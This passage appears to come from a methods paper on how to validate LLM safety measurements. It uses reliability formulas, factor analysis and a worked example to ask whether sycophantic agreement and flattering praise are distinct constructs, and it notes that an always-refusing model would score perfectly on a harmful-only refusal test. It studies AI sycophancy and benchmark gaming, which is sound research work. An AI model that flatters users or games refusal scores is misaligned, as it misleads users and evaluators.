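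A study should specify the sense of "non-unitary" it means and the population its claim covers, because studies that make different claims can seem to disagree. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes safety as one-dimensional because a single factor dominated responses to different kinds of harmful request in the benchmark MultiJail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three factors across eight benchmarks, including one of truthfulness. Both results could be right, since the first concerns kinds of harm within one benchmark and the second concerns differences between benchmarks. The MultiJail paper also infers that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, which is a claim about causes. It cites a high score (.942) on a standard check of whether data suit factor analysis, but data with several strong factors can score just as high.

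**Reliability.** Models react differently to particular wordings, test items and judges, and each kind of reaction adds noise. If M is the variance of models' true scores, and W, I and J are the variances of their reactions to wordings, items and judges, then, leaving aside other random error,

reliability = M / (M + W/w + I/i + J/j)

where w, i and j are the numbers of wordings, items and judges. Suppose M = 1, W = 1, I = 10 and J = .2, and a team uses 2 wordings, 200 items and 1 judge. The reliability is .57. Doubling the items raises it only to .58, while doubling the wordings raises it to .67. A team that reports only how consistent its items are would miss most of the noise.

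These reactions can be large. In the data from Gringras, about 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others, though only five models had complete data. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a ratio that also works for sycophancy. The ratio is W / (M + W) in the notation above, with tests in place of wordings. A value near 1 means the score describes a particular pairing of model and test rather than the model itself.

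LLM judges need the same check. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that each team chooses one wording of its scoring instructions, and that choice adds variance to its scores. Scoring the same responses under several wordings addresses this. The paper also recommends reporting the variance due to wording alongside the reliability, which depends on how much the responses vary.

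A study should measure each behavior with at least two methods, because with only one it can't separate differences between behaviors from differences between tests. Researchers could use multiple-choice questions and free answers to measure agreement, and a language-model judge and human raters to measure praise. The two measures of agreement should correlate more strongly with each other than with either measure of praise. Human ratings would also fill a gap that Batzner and colleagues identified, since none of the sycophancy evaluations they reviewed measured whether people perceive the model as sycophantic.

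For refusal, researchers should also calculate what a model would score by giving the same response every time. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, which uses records of agents' actions. Always answering "unsafe" earns .690 on the benchmark's main score, a higher score than five of the 21 real models got. Similarly, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests.

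The interval for the corrected correlation should lie wholly below the bound, and researchers should be able to prove that they chose the bound before seeing the data. Wang and colleagues wrote down their analysis rules in advance but call their results exploratory, because nobody independently dated the notes and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. After adjusting for knowledge, they found no significant link between three safety scores and success on ordinary tasks. Their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about .62 or more, so they conclude that this result does not establish discriminant validity.

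Differences in size can dominate a factor analysis of language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that an ordinary factor model of capability benchmarks produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size. A factor model that represented size separately removed that factor and fit better by indexes that penalize complexity. Safety scores may depend less on size, so researchers should report correlations with and without adjusting for it.

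Including several models from the same family mainly affects how precisely a correlation can be estimated. Wang and colleagues found an adjusted correlation of .72 between avoiding harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks in 19 models. The usual formula, which treats the models as independent, gives a confidence interval of roughly .4 to .9, but resampling whole developers gave .17 to .97.

Weak correlations can coexist with a useful total score, so researchers should look for a general factor before they drop the total. This takes at least three behaviors, because two give only one correlation between their factors, which is not enough to estimate two loadings on a general factor. It also takes many AI models. Wang and colleagues declined to claim any latent factors from 18 models, and a standard check on their data retained none. Researchers who choose a factor model using one set of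 AI models should test it on another.

A study should show that the proposed constructs relate differently to outside measures or respond differently to training. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a capability gets its meaning from its relations to other capabilities, as Cronbach and Meehl held for psychological constructs. The best evidence for two constructs is a crossed pattern, in which each measure predicts a different outcome better than the other measure does, because noise alone can't produce it. For instance, agreement might predict errors in medical advice better than praise does, while praise better predicts how often users return.

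Researchers can also look for a crossed pattern in training. They would train some copies of a model to agree less with false claims and others to praise less, then measure both behaviors in every copy and repeat the experiment with other models.

A low cosine between directions inside a model, or a selective steering effect, means little unless the study compares it with the result for two measures of the same behavior that use differently worded prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a measurement based on a direction inside each model. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number. Unlimited test items would raise the reliability from .018 to just .021, whereas unlimited wrappers, the text around each item, would raise it to .541.

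### How the proposal compares with published guidance

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 61% defined what they measured as a composite of several abilities or behaviors, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review recommends defining the target, identifying any sub-components and measuring them separately, controlling for the effects of format, and reporting uncertainty. The proposal is consistent with these recommendations but also requires evidence that the sub-components are distinct, because measuring them separately does not show this.

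Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, bases the required evidence on the claim, as the proposal does. Researchers who describe a model's behavior with a psychological construct need evidence of reliability, internal structure, and convergent and discriminant validity, but Lin requires interventions on the mechanism only when they treat a language model as a model of human thought. Under the proposal's stricter standard, researchers who claim separate causes for flattery and giving in should include an intervention even if they make no claims about humans.

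In a related review, Lin warns that training a model to be agreeable can push its answers to different questions in the same direction, which inflates the correlations between them and produces an artificial general factor. Researchers should therefore be as careful about calling sycophancy a single construct as about splitting it.

Guidance from psychology also emphasizes replication. Bowling and colleagues want anyone who proposes a construct to compare it with a wide range of existing ones, include outcomes, use several measures, collect data at two or more times, correct fully for measurement error, and replicate the result in several data sets. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* recommends that researchers who create a measure use a separate sample to show that it is not redundant. For language models, a separate sample should include new model families, not just new versions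 of the same ones.

### A worked case

Suppose a team tests 40 models for agreement with false claims and for excessive praise, and the two scores correlate at .25. When the team repeats the tests with new paraphrases, the reliabilities are .55 for agreement and .60 for praise. The team set a bound of .80 before collecting the data.

The correlation is not significantly different from zero, but this does not show that the behaviors are unrelated. With reliabilities of .55 and .60, noise would shrink any true correlation to √(.55 × .60) = .57 of its size, so the corrected correlation is about .44. The 95% interval for the observed correlation is -.07 to .52. Dividing both ends by .57 gives -.12 to .91, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. The two behaviors could be unrelated or almost the same, so the data cannot show whether they reflect one construct or two.

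The true uncertainty is probably larger. If the 40 models come from eight families of five, and half the variance in each score lies between families, the sample carries about as much information as 20 independent models. The corrected interval then runs from -.38 to 1.09.

The team could add models, paraphrases or both. The table shows the corrected interval in each case, assuming the models are independent and the estimate stays at .44. If the noise comes from wording, using five times as many paraphrases would raise the reliabilities to about .86 and .88.

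| Data | Corrected interval |
|---|---|
| 40 models, original tests | -.12 to .91 |
| 140 models, original tests | .15 to .70 |
| 40 models, five times as many paraphrases | .09 to .71 |
| 140 models, five times as many paraphrases | .26 to .59 |

Adding paraphrases helps about as much as adding another 100 models and is much easier. If the true correlation is .44, giving the longer tests to 40 independent models has about an 80% chance of bringing the upper limit below .80. If the true correlation is .95, the lower limit would typically be about .80, which would give the team good evidence that the tests are nearly interchangeable.

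An interval of .09 to .71 would show that the two tests rank models differently, but not why. General capability might account for some of the correlation. If a perfectly reliable knowledge test correlated at -.40 with agreement scores and -.30 with praise scores, the corrected correlation among equally capable models would be .29 instead of .44.

The team also needs a second measure of each behavior. Suppose the two measures of praise correlate at .80 after correction, the two measures of agreement do too, and every correlation between praise and agreement is near .40. The low correlations then reflect a difference between the behaviors. If the two measures of praise correlate at only .45, the case for separating praise from agreement is hardly better than the case for separating the two measures of praise.

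A training experiment could show whether sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise need separate constructs. Suppose training against agreement lowers it by 15 percentage points and praise by 1, while training against praise lowers praise by 12 points and agreement by 1. If these differences are measured precisely and recur in several models, they are strong evidence that the behaviors have at least partly separate causes. If each kind of training instead lowers its target by about 15 points and the other behavior by 7, the behaviors probably share a cause but also differ in some way.

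### Three verdicts

The verdict should be **undecided** when the interval includes the bound or when each behavior has only one measure. The team should publish both scores, with their reliabilities and the corrected interval, and say that the structure is unknown. Each score should be named for what its test measures, such as "agreement with false claims". When nobody has measured how people perceive the responses, Batzner and colleagues suggest "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead of "sycophancy".

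Developers can act on urgent safety problems before meeting these criteria, which apply only to claims about constructs. If a model flatters distressed users, its developer doesn't have to wait for results from 140 models and a training experiment. It can report praise and agreement separately today, check both after every change, and hold back a release if either gets worse, without claiming that they are separate constructs. This protects against most of the harm from wrongly treating them as one.

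Testing separate scores raises the risk of false positives. If a change has no real effect and the developer tests ten independent scores at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change. The developer should therefore decide in advance which scores matter most, or use a stricter threshold. Bean and colleagues accept that some benchmarks won't satisfy their whole checklist, but they ask researchers to explain each item they skip. A safety team could likewise say which criteria it has not yet met.

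A study should treat several behaviors as **one construct with distinct parts** when they share a general factor but also differ reliably in what they predict or how they respond to training. Researchers should then report an overall score and a score for each part, and a developer should not claim to have reduced the whole construct unless every part was measured.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is an example, although it concerns people's ratings of conversations rather than differences between models. Three correlated factors fit the ratings much better than one. A general factor still accounted for 70% of the variance in the total score in one study and 61% in the next, though including chatbots instructed to be sycophantic probably raised these figures. Readers trusted a chatbot less when they rated it higher on one factor, obsequiousness (correlations of -.26 and -.34), and more when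 they rated it higher on another, excitement (.24 and .25). The total score correlated with trust at only -.08 and -.11, so using it alone would have hidden both relations.

A study should call the behaviors **separate constructs** only if the interval lies entirely below the bound, at least two methods show the same pattern, no general factor is strong enough to make the total useful, and the behaviors have different outside correlates or respond differently to training. Researchers should then name the behaviors separately, stop reporting a total, and stop treating findings about one as evidence about the other. They should also repeat the main comparisons in new model families, and merge the constructs again if the differences disappear.
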